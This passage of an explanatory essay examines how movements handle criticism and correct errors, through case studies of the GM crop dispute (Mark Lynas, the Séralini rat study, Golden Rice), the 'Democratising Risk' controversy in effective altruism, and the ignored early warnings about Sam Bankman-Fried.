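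Few researchers worked on nuclear winter in the years after the correction, from 1990 to 2007, and many policymakers came to regard the theory as disproved, although Thompson and Schneider had never said it was. Toon told the Future of Life Institute that he was surprised by how little interest there was when he and Robock took up the subject again. Interest had fallen largely because the Cold War was over and people no longer expected a nuclear war, but the theory's reputation for exaggeration also gave officials an easy reason to ignore it. For more than fifteen years, there was little research on how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere.

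## Genetically modified crops: a movement that held its position and members who left it

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began growing them widely in the mid-1990s, mainly soybeans, maize and cotton that survive weedkillers or resist insects. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other environmental groups campaigned against them almost from the start. The evidence that approved GM foods are safe to eat has since grown much stronger. Some campaigners changed their minds, but the main groups kept opposing the crops.

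### Health, ecology and corporate power

The evidence is clearest on health. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) quotes a statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that eating ingredients from GM crops is no riskier than eating the same ingredients from conventionally bred ones. According to the association, the World Health Organization, the US National Academy of Sciences and every other respected body that had examined the evidence agreed. In a 2015 survey, however, 88% of the association's members but only 37% of US adults thought GM food was safe to eat, a wider gap than on evolution or climate change. The scientific conclusion covers crops that have already been examined, and a new one could still contain an allergen.

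Ecological effects depend more on the crop and on how farmers use it. Cotton that resists insects can need less insecticide, while crops that tolerate weedkiller make it easier to spray more of it. Scott et al. cite two reviews that found no meaningful environmental risks beyond those of conventional farming, a finding that will not reassure people who think conventional farming already does serious harm to the countryside.

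*Seeds of Science*, Deben's review of a book on the dispute, explains activists' worry that a world in which three huge companies control seed production will favor the rich even more. Someone could eat GM maize every day and still oppose it for this reason, so a feeding trial that shows the maize is safe does not answer the objection. Nor does evidence that a seed company behaves badly show that its maize is toxic.

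### Would evidence change an opponent's mind?

Scott et al. wanted to know how many opponents of GM food would object to it whatever the evidence. In 2013 they recruited 1,022 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants read statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including one that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called people absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with that statement.

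The researchers excluded 56 people whose answers contradicted each other and classified 515 of the remaining 803 (64%) as opponents. Of these, 366 were absolutists (71% of opponents and 46% of everyone classified). Absolutists also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating a GM tomato or apple. In a separate pilot study, some people rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before they gave their position. They were about as likely to take the absolute position (29%) as people who had not yet seen the arguments (35%).

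This measure differs from the usual questions about moral conviction, and people may find it too hard to answer as intended. Someone who is sure that GM food is dangerous has to imagine that it is not, and may instead answer whether it should be banned. Scott et al. doubted that absolutists were as firm as they claimed, since many probably ate GM corn and soy in packaged food without knowing it. They also asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% of the people they classified were absolutists about that. Either absolute moral rules are very common, or people readily agree with statements that sound like them.

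Critics soon challenged the survey. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) argued that perceived harm predicted the absolutists' judgments far better than disgust did. The original team disputed this. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) linked absolute opposition to a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange things rather than disgusted by them. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, the same three researchers and a colleague then tested the survey's key question in five studies. They found that most supposed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When they clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to almost zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful.

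The original team again found high percentages in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), which surveyed 1,599 people. Among opponents, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France said they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits. These people were also less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it, so their answers reflect real opposition. But that opposition could still come from a belief that the food is dangerous, which would also lead people to refuse it and campaign against it.

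A German survey gives another reason to doubt that people take such statements literally. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) gave opponents of genetic engineering three absolutist statements and supporters three mirror-image ones, including that it should be allowed however great its risks and small its benefits. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.3 statements and supporters with 1.4. Few supporters can want farmers to grow a dangerous crop with no benefits, so some who agreed were probably just expressing support for genetic engineering.

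The disagreement matters for error correction. If most opponents are true absolutists, safety research won't change their minds. If Royzman's team is right, most opponents would accept GM food once they believed it was safe, and the obstacle is that they don't trust the people who tell them it is.

### Mark Lynas changes sides

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, tore up GM crops in the late 1990s. He apologized for this at the Oxford Farming Conference on January 3, 2013, in a speech published as *Mark Lynas on the benefits of GM* (2013). He said his change of mind began with his work on climate change. While writing two books on the subject, he learned to read scientific papers, and he was soon lecturing climate skeptics about peer review and scientific consensus. Yet in 2008 he was still attacking GM crops in *The Guardian*, and he said he did not think he had read a peer-reviewed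 paper on biotechnology by then.

A reader's comment under that article unsettled Lynas. The reader asked whether he also opposed the wheel because car companies sold it, if he opposed GM crops because big corporations sold them. Lynas started reading and decided that one belief after another was a myth. For example, he had assumed that GM crops needed more chemicals, but learned that insect-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide.

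He later gave a less flattering explanation. According to Alliance for Science's *GMOs moving beyond narrow caricatures* (2018), a friend's review of his book *Seeds of Science*, he came to think he had changed his tribe more than his mind, moving from radical environmentalists to science writers, among whom he cared about his credibility. Both accounts can be true, since the reader's question gave him a reason to check his beliefs and his standing among climate scientists made it embarrassing not to.

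Lynas was no less moralistic after he corrected his factual beliefs, and he now directed his moral criticism at his old allies. In the same speech he called Greenpeace's opposition to one GM crop "immoral and inhumane" and declared that the debate about GM was over.

Those allies mostly attributed his conversion to his motives and vanity. Jonathan Matthews, who runs the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, asked in *The Repentant Environmentalist* (2013) whether the speech was best understood as public relations. He pointed to leaked emails from 2011 in which EuropaBio, a biotechnology lobby group, discussed recruiting unpaid "ambassadors" who would appear independent. Lynas was on the list of candidates. Lynas and the others all denied that they had been recruited, and EuropaBio's wish to recruit him is weak evidence that it did.

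Matthews's criticism of Lynas's account of his past was better supported. Lynas had said he "helped to start the anti-GM movement" in the mid-1990s, and journalists called him its founder or godfather. Matthews listed organizations that had worked on the issue for years before then. Sue Mayer, a leader of the British campaign throughout the 1990s, told Lynas that the claim was "very misleading" and that he should be ashamed. Other former colleagues signed a statement saying they did not recognize the significance people were attributing to his contribution. In his 2018 book, Lynas wrote that he "rather agreed with them".

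The allies therefore corrected a real error about whether Lynas had founded the movement, and he eventually accepted the correction. But that error had no bearing on whether cotton farmers were using less insecticide. Matthews (2013), in *How to vilify a movement*, came closer to the substance of the dispute by quoting an earlier talk in which Lynas said that some of his technological proposals came from "my own politics" and not from science, but by the end of the article he was accusing Lynas and like-minded writers of "black propaganda" against environmentalists. In *Mark Lynas yet again fabricates his past and smears friends*, Matthews says that Lynas had made a similar accusation against him, calling him "an industry shill for Big Organic".

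### The Séralini rats

Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist known for opposing GM crops, published a study in September 2012 that seemed to confirm campaigners' fears. His team had fed rats for two years on the GM maize NK603, Roundup (the weedkiller it tolerates), or both, and reported more tumors and more liver and kidney damage than in the control group. Monsanto, the American company that campaigners distrusted most, made both products.

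Governments reacted within weeks. According to AgFunderNews' *Controversial GMO Rat Study Retracted After Severe Criticism*, Russia suspended imports of the maize, Kenya banned GM crops, and France's prime minister promised to seek a European ban if other researchers confirmed the results.

Many scientists thought the study could not support its conclusions. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, and this strain often develops tumors anyway, in up to 70% of males and 87% of females according to Food Safety News' *Controversial Seralini GMO study retracted from journal* (2013). Séralini's team replied in the *Republished study* that they had been following up Monsanto's own 90-day trial and had no reason to plan a cancer study with 50 rats per group. This is a reasonable defense of the liver and kidney measurements, but news coverage focused on the tumors.

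The journal's editor, Wallace Hayes, examined the raw data, found no fraud, and asked Séralini to withdraw the paper. When Séralini refused, Hayes retracted it on the grounds that the results, "while not incorrect", were inconclusive. This was an odd reason, because journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and many published findings are inconclusive. Portier, Goldman and Goldstein (2014) warned in *Inconclusive Findings* that the decision set a precedent with serious implications for research on environmental health. Another journal republished the paper in June 2014 without a new peer review.

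Séralini's team believed Monsanto had influenced the retraction. They blamed the journal's appointment of Richard Goodman, a biologist who had worked for the company for seven years. Goodman told Scientific American that he had no part in the decision (*Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted*). In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014) also accused critics of hiding conflicts of interest.

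Some of this suspicion turned out to be right. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) describes documents from a lawsuit that show Monsanto coordinating with several of the study's critics while trying to hide its involvement. A week after publication, a Monsanto executive wrote that the company must not be seen to provide the analysis that led to a retraction. The next day, an employee of CropLife, an industry group, urged people to write to the journal because Hayes was ready to act but needed "more letters and voices", according to an email in U.S. Right to Know's *Plaintiffs exhibit Monsanto and CropLife emails re Seralini study retraction* (2019). Hayes had a contract with Monsanto for part of his time as editor. He said it was not in force when he retracted the paper and played no role in his decision.

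The study was still weak. Bruce Chassy, a food scientist who called for the retraction, had received Monsanto money through his university, but many critics had no such ties. Alexander Panchin, a Russian biologist, commented under the Retraction Watch article that he had run his own statistics on the published data and found no significant differences between the groups. Another reader objected that the paper did contain some statistical tests, and Panchin agreed that he had meant only the claims of harm, a small, ordinary correction of a kind that was rare in this dispute.

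Monsanto's secrecy made the criticism less persuasive, because readers who learned that the company had organized some of the critics had reason to suspect the rest, as in the worked model where a nonprofit judges its critics as a bloc. A new experiment was a better response. The European Union paid for two-year feeding trials that followed international guidelines, and *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion* set out a plan to publish the results openly. More than six years after the tumor photographs, Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) reported in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* that they had found no adverse effects in rats fed NK603.

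### Golden Rice and the charge of killing children

Supporters of GM crops made the gravest moral accusations in the dispute. Golden Rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Public researchers developed the rice, so the usual complaint about corporate profits applies less to it.

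In his Oxford speech, Lynas said that overregulation had delayed Golden Rice for more than a decade. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer critical of environmentalists, wrote that about 8 million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during a 12-year delay. He counted every death from the deficiency, as if the rice would have reached and saved every child. In 2013, after these and similar claims, the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, announced that the rice would not be ready for farmers for at least two more years. The institute had not yet shown that the rice reduced vitamin A deficiency. Breeders had first put the genes into varieties that grow poorly in Asian fields, and moving the genes into better varieties took years.

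In 2016, 110 Nobel laureates signed a public letter asking Greenpeace to "cease and desist" from its campaign against Golden Rice. They accused opponents of misrepresenting the risks and used the phrase "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice, and that it had failed as a solution and was still not on sale after more than 20 years of research. It also accused companies of overhyping Golden Rice to win approval for more profitable GM crops. Both sides attached an accusation to a factual point, the laureates about safety and Greenpeace about whether the rice was ready.

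Greenpeace's answer later became harder to defend, because opponents did block the rice. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024, an appeals court there revoked the permit, citing the lack of scientific agreement on safety, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a farmers' network and others. How many children this harms depends on how much of the rice families would have eaten and on how much vitamin A the children get from other sources, such as capsules.

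### What a change of position cost

Lynas later said that people he knew in Oxford crossed the road to avoid him, and compared his old friends' statement to denunciations in Maoist China. Matthews replied that the statement was a measured fact-check, and that Lynas had been publicly supporting GM crops since 2010. Lynas also gained from the speech, so his honesty hurt him less than it would have hurt someone without a second community to join. People downloaded the speech more than 130,000 times within days, and he went on to work for the Alliance for Science, which promotes biotechnology and has had funding from the Gates Foundation.

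A campaign group can't change sides as easily as one of its members can. In *Mark Lynas in conversation with Charlie Gillis*, Lynas said that political leaders rarely admit a U-turn because their followers' belief in them depends on an "aura of invincibility". Groups also depend on donors. In the German survey, 35% of opponents said they would give 5 euros to a group fighting genetic engineering, while 24% of supporters said they would give it to a group promoting it. The choice was hypothetical, but a group that reversed its position could expect to lose some of its most committed supporters. Groups can make exceptions more easily. During a food crisis in southern Africa, Greenpeace encouraged governments to accept food aid despite its fears that GM grain would contaminate local seed, according to a letter that the environmentalist Adam Werbach described.

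European regulators changed course slowly and did not apologize. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules for GM crops also covered gene-edited plants. Scientists make these plants by changing DNA at chosen points, often without adding a gene from another species. Germany's national academy of sciences said the EU's framework had no scientific justification. By then the German chemical company BASF had already moved its plant biotechnology unit to the United States.

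In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones. They excluded plants edited to tolerate weedkillers from these lighter rules and required companies to disclose their patents, which partly addressed the concerns about ecology and corporate power. The older rules would still apply to crops with genes from unrelated species, so nobody had to say that those rules had been a mistake.

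## Effective altruism and its critics: the dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp hoped to improve effective altruism and criticized it while working at research institutes close to it, whereas Mark Lynas had left the campaign against GM crops before he denounced it. In December 2021 they published "Democratising Risk", a paper on the study of existential risk, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer said that senior people in the field had tried to stop them from publishing.

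### What the paper argued

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that an unusual set of moral beliefs had shaped the whole field. They called this set the techno-utopian approach and traced it mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It combines three beliefs: transhumanism, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond the human; total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being and so favors creating more happy people; and strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people ought to do whatever is best for the very distant future.

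Together, these beliefs can make a tiny change in risk look enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an average of 10 million lives. They object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and that putting numbers on personal guesses makes them look scientific.

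Cremer and Kemp also objected to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as a catastrophe. Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They wanted researchers to separate the study of what could kill everyone from the question of which futures are worth having, because people with very different values can work together on preventing extinction.

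"Democratising Risk" criticised researchers for taking one hazard at a time and asking whether it could kill everybody. Specialists in climate and disasters also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. For example, if countries were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a war stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise sharply while countries were already struggling to recover. Assessing the spraying on its own might not reveal a global threat.

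Cremer and Kemp worried most about the response to existential risk. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and extinction is the largest emergency anyone can claim. They also asked why scholars who blamed new technology for most of the danger so rarely discussed stopping it. The field seemed more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI, and they suspected this was because AI is central to the techno-utopian vision. They wanted a wider range of scholars in the field, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy proposals.

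### What Cremer reported and what others confirmed

Cremer (2021) announced the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish. The paper was in its 28th version and had been reviewed by more than 20 people. Many disagreed respectfully and improved it, but others accused the pair of lacking rigor and having bad intentions.

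According to Cremer, some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication. They mostly feared that criticism of the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said she did not know whether this fear was justified. She also said many people had thanked her privately for a paper they would not have dared to write.

Cremer didn't name the reviewers, which protected them but made her account hard to check. Two commenters gave it some support. One, Joey, had heard the same warning about central figures and funding "multiple times from different sources". The other first wrote that only a cartoon villain would say such a thing, but after a private call with Cremer he accepted that people with a track record in the field had discouraged publication because of funding. He thought this had happened in particular circumstances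 that did not apply throughout the movement. His evidence came from Cremer, so it was not independent, but he had started out doubting her.

Nobody in the thread confirmed the lost friendships or the accusations of bad intentions, and no reviewer explained or disputed the advice against publishing. The evidence is weaker still for Cremer's claim that a reviewer's identification with effective altruism best predicted a hostile reaction. She based it on her impression of about 20 people, and committed members may have been harsher partly because they knew the literature and noticed what the paper left out.

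### What the funders said

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, replied that he was pained to hear about the pressure, and offered to help fund critical work. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the pair or their institutions in his funding decisions. A third said that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, said the fund was interested in paying for critiques.

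A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy argued that the fears were unwarranted. The funder had steadily supported Cremer's institute and listed no grants to Kemp's, so it had no funding there to cut. He had spent a lot of time looking for clear proof of such punishment and found none. The charge that Cremer and Kemp had bad intentions troubled him more, and it made him angry on their behalf.

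Cremer agreed that she had not seen enough evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was concerned that less senior people had acted on it anyway. This is plausible even if every funder was sincere, since many of the scientists in Kempner's study censored their grant applications although they had lost no funding.

The funders' promises were useful because critics could later quote them, but they did not show whether criticism affects grants. To find out, someone would have to compare critics' grant outcomes with those of similar applicants who had kept quiet. Even that comparison would miss people who never wrote their criticism down.

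### Was the paper any good?

Several commenters thought the paper's quality explained its bad reception. One, Rubi, said it covered too much, asserted many points without arguing for them and did not address obvious replies. For example, Cremer and Kemp said it was unclear why speeding up safer technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would work better than bans, but did not discuss the case for that approach. Cremer answered that they had meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and that nobody asked orthodox papers to address every counterargument.

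Another objection concerned how "Democratising Risk" described Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world". Bostrom argued that if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilization, extreme surveillance might be one of the few ways to survive. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the essay "argues for the need" for such surveillance, omitting the condition. Cremer replied that the essay had appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that readers' likely interpretation mattered more than Bostrom's intention. That is a fair reason to worry about the essay's influence, but the paper should still have stated Bostrom's argument accurately.

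The most useful criticism came later, from a commenter who checked some of the citations. Cremer and Kemp wrote that democracies make war less likely, but their source was about war between democracies, and a review of the wider research found little or no link between democracy and war in general. They also credited a treaty with stopping research into weather control, but their source described serious technical obstacles too. Anyone could check these two points without deciding whether Cremer was honest or the movement was healthy. The commenter also thought the reported pressure on Cremer and Kemp was unjust, and regretted that so much of the discussion had been about it.

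Other readers accepted parts of the paper. One said it had persuaded him to treat technological progress as less inevitable and to prefer precise terms such as "extinction risk". But he pointed out that someone who cared only about ordinary humans, and valued future generations at 1% of the present one, would often make the same choices as a techno-utopian. If so, the moral beliefs the paper attacked mattered less to the field's practical priorities than Cremer and Kemp suggested.

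### Suspicion on both sides

One commenter noticed that Cremer's post said much more about her courage than about the paper's claims, and wondered whether she was exaggerating to win sympathy or funding. Her former adviser at the Future of Humanity Institute replied that he was confident she meant well, although he had not reviewed the paper or seen the exchanges with reviewers. The commenter thanked him and became less suspicious. In a small community, a personal reference can quickly settle doubts about someone's character, but not about their evidence.

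Cremer's defenders were suspicious too. An anonymous user found it odd that Rubi had commented under an unfamiliar name, and mentioned a senior researcher who had criticized an early draft. The researcher had to deny being Rubi, and a moderator objected to the insinuation. The exchange was irrelevant to whether the paper had skipped the obvious replies.

Readers later learned that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had co-written an early draft. The forum had banned Torres, and several people in the movement had accused Torres of harassment. One commenter called the failure to disclose Torres's role "extremely deceptive". Cremer said that she and Kemp had parted from Torres over tone and content, and had then written a completely different paper. She admitted that they had also expected Torres's name to make readers dismiss the arguments. By her account, the people who opposed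 publication had not known about Torres's involvement, so it can't explain their advice.

Commenters in the thread also debated whether to read critics who act in bad faith. One compared Torres's writings to tobacco-industry research and argued that someone looking only for damaging quotations will produce a misleading selection, even if each quotation is real. Another replied that a rule against hearing people with grudges would let organizations dismiss anyone they had once rejected for a job. He would distrust a hostile critic's choice of quotations, but he thought a genuine email in which a leader threatened to fire a dissenter would be damning whoever produced it. This approach is sensible because it discounts only the evidence that depends on the critic's honesty.

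### Prizes for criticism

In June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of the theory and practice of effective altruism and offered $100,000 in prizes. Entrants could submit anything from a fact-check to a philosophical critique, and the top prizes were $20,000 each. The contest drew 341 entries, 31 of which shared $120,000.

*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, a response to the announcement, praised the organizers for paying for public criticism at all. But it pointed to what the organizers said they would not reward, and objected that the rules favored suggestions for doing effective altruism better over doubts about whether its basic approach was right. Others repeated this complaint after the results came out.

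The leading winning entries were indeed technical. One reviewed the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities, and another examined a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. But such criticism can have large effects, since GiveWell's model helps direct a great deal of money and Open Philanthropy had used the forecast in its planning. The judges also gave an honorable mention to an essay arguing that the movement was too relaxed about climate change, which was one of Cremer and Kemp's complaints.

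*What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 entries, reported dozens of new points but also much repetition, with some objections dating back to 2011. The judge noted that the repetition could mean that the movement ignores its critics, that critics don't read earlier work, or that there are only a few natural objections to make. A planned public list of valid criticisms was supposed to help distinguish these explanations. Such a list would be more informative than a prize because it could show whether anyone had fixed each problem.

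Offering a prize for criticism does not necessarily change a funder's mind. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for challenges to its views on AI, with first prizes of $50,000. It also gave $75,000 to the organizers of a forecasting tournament whose results it called the best recent challenge to those views. In the comments under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader asked whether the funder was now less worried about AI. A representative replied that its staff held varied opinions and that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much. The judges may have been stubborn, or the best arguments they received may not have been strong enough. Either way, the amount of prize money shows how much a funder wants to hear criticism, but it is little evidence of how much the funder learns from it.

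### Shallow and deep critique

"Doing EA Better", an essay by an anonymous group of effective altruists, appeared in January 2023, two months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement. The group said that effective altruists welcomed shallow critiques, which suggest small technical adjustments in the movement's own language, but resisted deep ones, which call for major changes or challenge prominent people and their ideas, and which can make the critic look like an outsider.

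This distinction fits some of the evidence. The contest paid well for corrections to models, while Cremer reported pressure over a paper that challenged the field's founders. It also fits the experience Michael Plant described in the thread under Cremer's post. Plant had spent six years urging GiveWell to measure charities by their effect on people's happiness, and felt that its staff saw him as a crank. But in 2022 GiveWell accepted a narrower criticism from his institute, that GiveWell's estimate for deworming programs had ignored how the benefits might fade, and paid the institute a prize.

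But a critic whose proposal fails can always say that it was too deep for the movement to accept. An Open Philanthropy employee told Plant that he had looked into happiness research in 2015 and found serious problems with its measures and studies. The employee had published some notes from his interviews but never a full explanation. Without one, Plant would have found it hard to tell a considered rejection from being ignored. Funders could avoid some of this resentment by publishing a short note on why they turned an idea down.

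Some proposals for deep change are also impractical. Cremer's post called for breaking up the big funding bodies, and a commenter pointed out that only the donors could do this, by giving their money to people who did not share their values. "Doing EA Better" was popular with forum users, who gave it more than 250 points. But voting for an essay takes almost no effort, and the largest funders did not hand control of their grants to ordinary members.

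### A nutritional objection as a threat to animals

In 2023 the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand accused vegan advocates in the movement of obstructing an honest discussion of nutrition. She said that a vegan diet involves trade-offs, that some people do badly on it, and that advocates often failed to tell new vegans about supplements. She did not claim that the diet is unhealthy for everyone. She had earlier arranged blood tests for a small group of people and found some iron deficiencies. The group was too small to show how common the problem was, but the results were a good reason to test more people.

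Van Nostrand collected responses she had received. Some people warned that raising the subject would cause more animal suffering, because readers would use it as an excuse to eat meat. Others argued at length against a claim she had not made, that nobody can be a healthy vegan. Her critics replied that a few commenters did not represent vegan advocates, many of whom openly recommend supplements.

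The motive behind the warning about animals resembles the unselfish motives that Clark and colleagues found behind scientific censorship. The warning may have been correct, since some readers probably did want an excuse, but it has no bearing on anyone's iron levels. Silence could also hurt the cause, because a new vegan who becomes ill without knowing why is likely to give up the diet and stop trusting the people who recommended it.

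### Which explanation fits best

If weak arguments had been the only problem with "Democratising Risk", reviewers would have had good reason to ask for revisions or say the paper was not ready, but no need to warn about grants. The paper's flaws do help explain why many readers were not persuaded once it came out.

Dependence on a few funders explains the reported advice better, because funding was the reason the senior scholars gave. Deference to senior people strengthened the effect, because a junior researcher usually can't ask a billionaire's foundation for its views and so relies on them, though they may be guessing. Plant described a similar effect that involved no threat. When he presented his work, people asked what GiveWell thought of it and took GiveWell's silence as a reason to dismiss the work.

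Moral framing better explains the accusations of bad intentions and some reviewers' complaint, as Cremer reported it, that the paper wasn't "loving enough". Rubi made a more reasonable moral argument, that if bad arguments would do harm when people believed them, it was "not only the right but the responsibility of funders to reduce their reach". Rubi was speaking generally and later explained that this meant declining to pay for such arguments, not censoring them. Other commenters still found the idea dangerous, since funders would have to judge which arguments were bad and might easily mistake criticism of themselves for bad arguments. Cremer also moralized the dispute, writing that the movement had to reform "to stay on the right side of history".

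The vegan dispute is a clearer case of moral framing, because the objectors cited harm to animals and no grant seemed to be at stake. In the dispute over Cremer and Kemp's paper, concerns about money and rank probably did more damage than moral framing, although this conclusion depends heavily on Cremer's account of private conversations.

### What had changed by 2026

Cremer and Kemp published their paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed that April, after years of administrative conflict with Oxford University. The field still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Anthropic pledges could reduce that dependence, but the new money would come from people whose wealth depends on a single AI company, so researchers who wanted to criticize that company might have even more to fear.

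Cremer and Kemp said the field neglected the question of whether to stop building a dangerous technology. That question has since become one of the main disputes in AI safety. Rapid progress in AI probably did far more to cause this than their paper about methodology, but researchers who want to discuss a moratorium now have many more people to discuss it with than they did in 2021.

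## The early warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Some reviewers of "Democratising Risk" accused its authors of bad intentions on little evidence. Three years before the paper came out, former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried had told leaders of the same movement, effective altruism, that he was dishonest. The colleagues were right and had good evidence, but the leaders gave it too little weight.

### A donor and his fraud

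Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving his money away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the effective altruism movement's main organizations. They planned to donate half the profits. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where the public could trade and store cryptocurrency. It made him worth about $20 billion on paper, and he said he would give away around 99% of his wealth. His FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months of 2022.

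FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing it, as the crypto news site Coinspeaker reports, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said that since 2019 he had spent customers' money on Alameda's trading, his own investments, political donations and charity.

### The walkout at Alameda

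TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) gives the fullest account of the early warnings, drawing on documents and interviews with seven people, several of them anonymous. Within months of Alameda's launch, its managers were finding what one called dangerous shortcuts that Bankman-Fried had concealed. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, said the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. A former employee made the same complaint in Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*. Two people told TIME that he had registered himself as Alameda's sole owner, although early executives believed he had agreed to hold 40%. Three people alleged that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

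In April 2018, four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting and asked him to resign. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He turned them down the next day, and the four left along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. According to DL News, Mac Aulay later said she left because of "concerns over risk management and business ethics" and missing millions.

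Former colleagues give differing accounts of Bankman-Fried. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023) describes giving up a company he had founded to join Alameda and quitting about three months later. He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. But Bankman-Fried also paid him in cash for shares they had agreed on only verbally, which West considered more than fair, and did not stop West from telling job applicants to stay away. Another former colleague told TIME that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy people who challenged him and had boasted that the movement's leaders would believe him over them. Both accounts could be accurate, since he may have treated a rival manager differently from a recent hire.

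### What the leaders heard

TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and to Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Sources said the leaders played the concerns down as typical startup squabbles or "he said-she said". One person wrote in an email at the time that MacAskill had dismissed their doubts as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the earlier debate within days of FTX's bankruptcy.

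In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), published in April 2024, MacAskill calls the split a management dispute that he heard about only afterward. The people who left described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to settle for a lower return. He believed them when they said that Alameda was going to fail. But the investor closest to the dispute, whom he considered the most reliable source, kept some money in the firm and saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill writes that Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019 because the board was reforming and he was busy, though a colleague had also pointed out that the Centre now employed people who were unhappy with him.

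MacAskill showed his account of the split to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate. But it differs from TIME's on the most important point, because TIME's sources say they warned MacAskill about lying and broken promises, while the complaints he lists are about competence and appetite for risk. One reader asked him to explain the difference. Another objected that "management dispute" was misleading, because Alameda had lost track of $4 million and Bankman-Fried had refused to tell investors. A participant in the walkout then checked the agenda for the April meeting and found no mention of the $4 million, though he did not think the dispute had been benign.

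Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay over the phone in late 2018. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay at the time but was not on the call. MacAskill said in a podcast, which a reader quoted under his post, that he remembered a heated conversation but no threat, and thought it had been about something else. He said he had since contacted the other person, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

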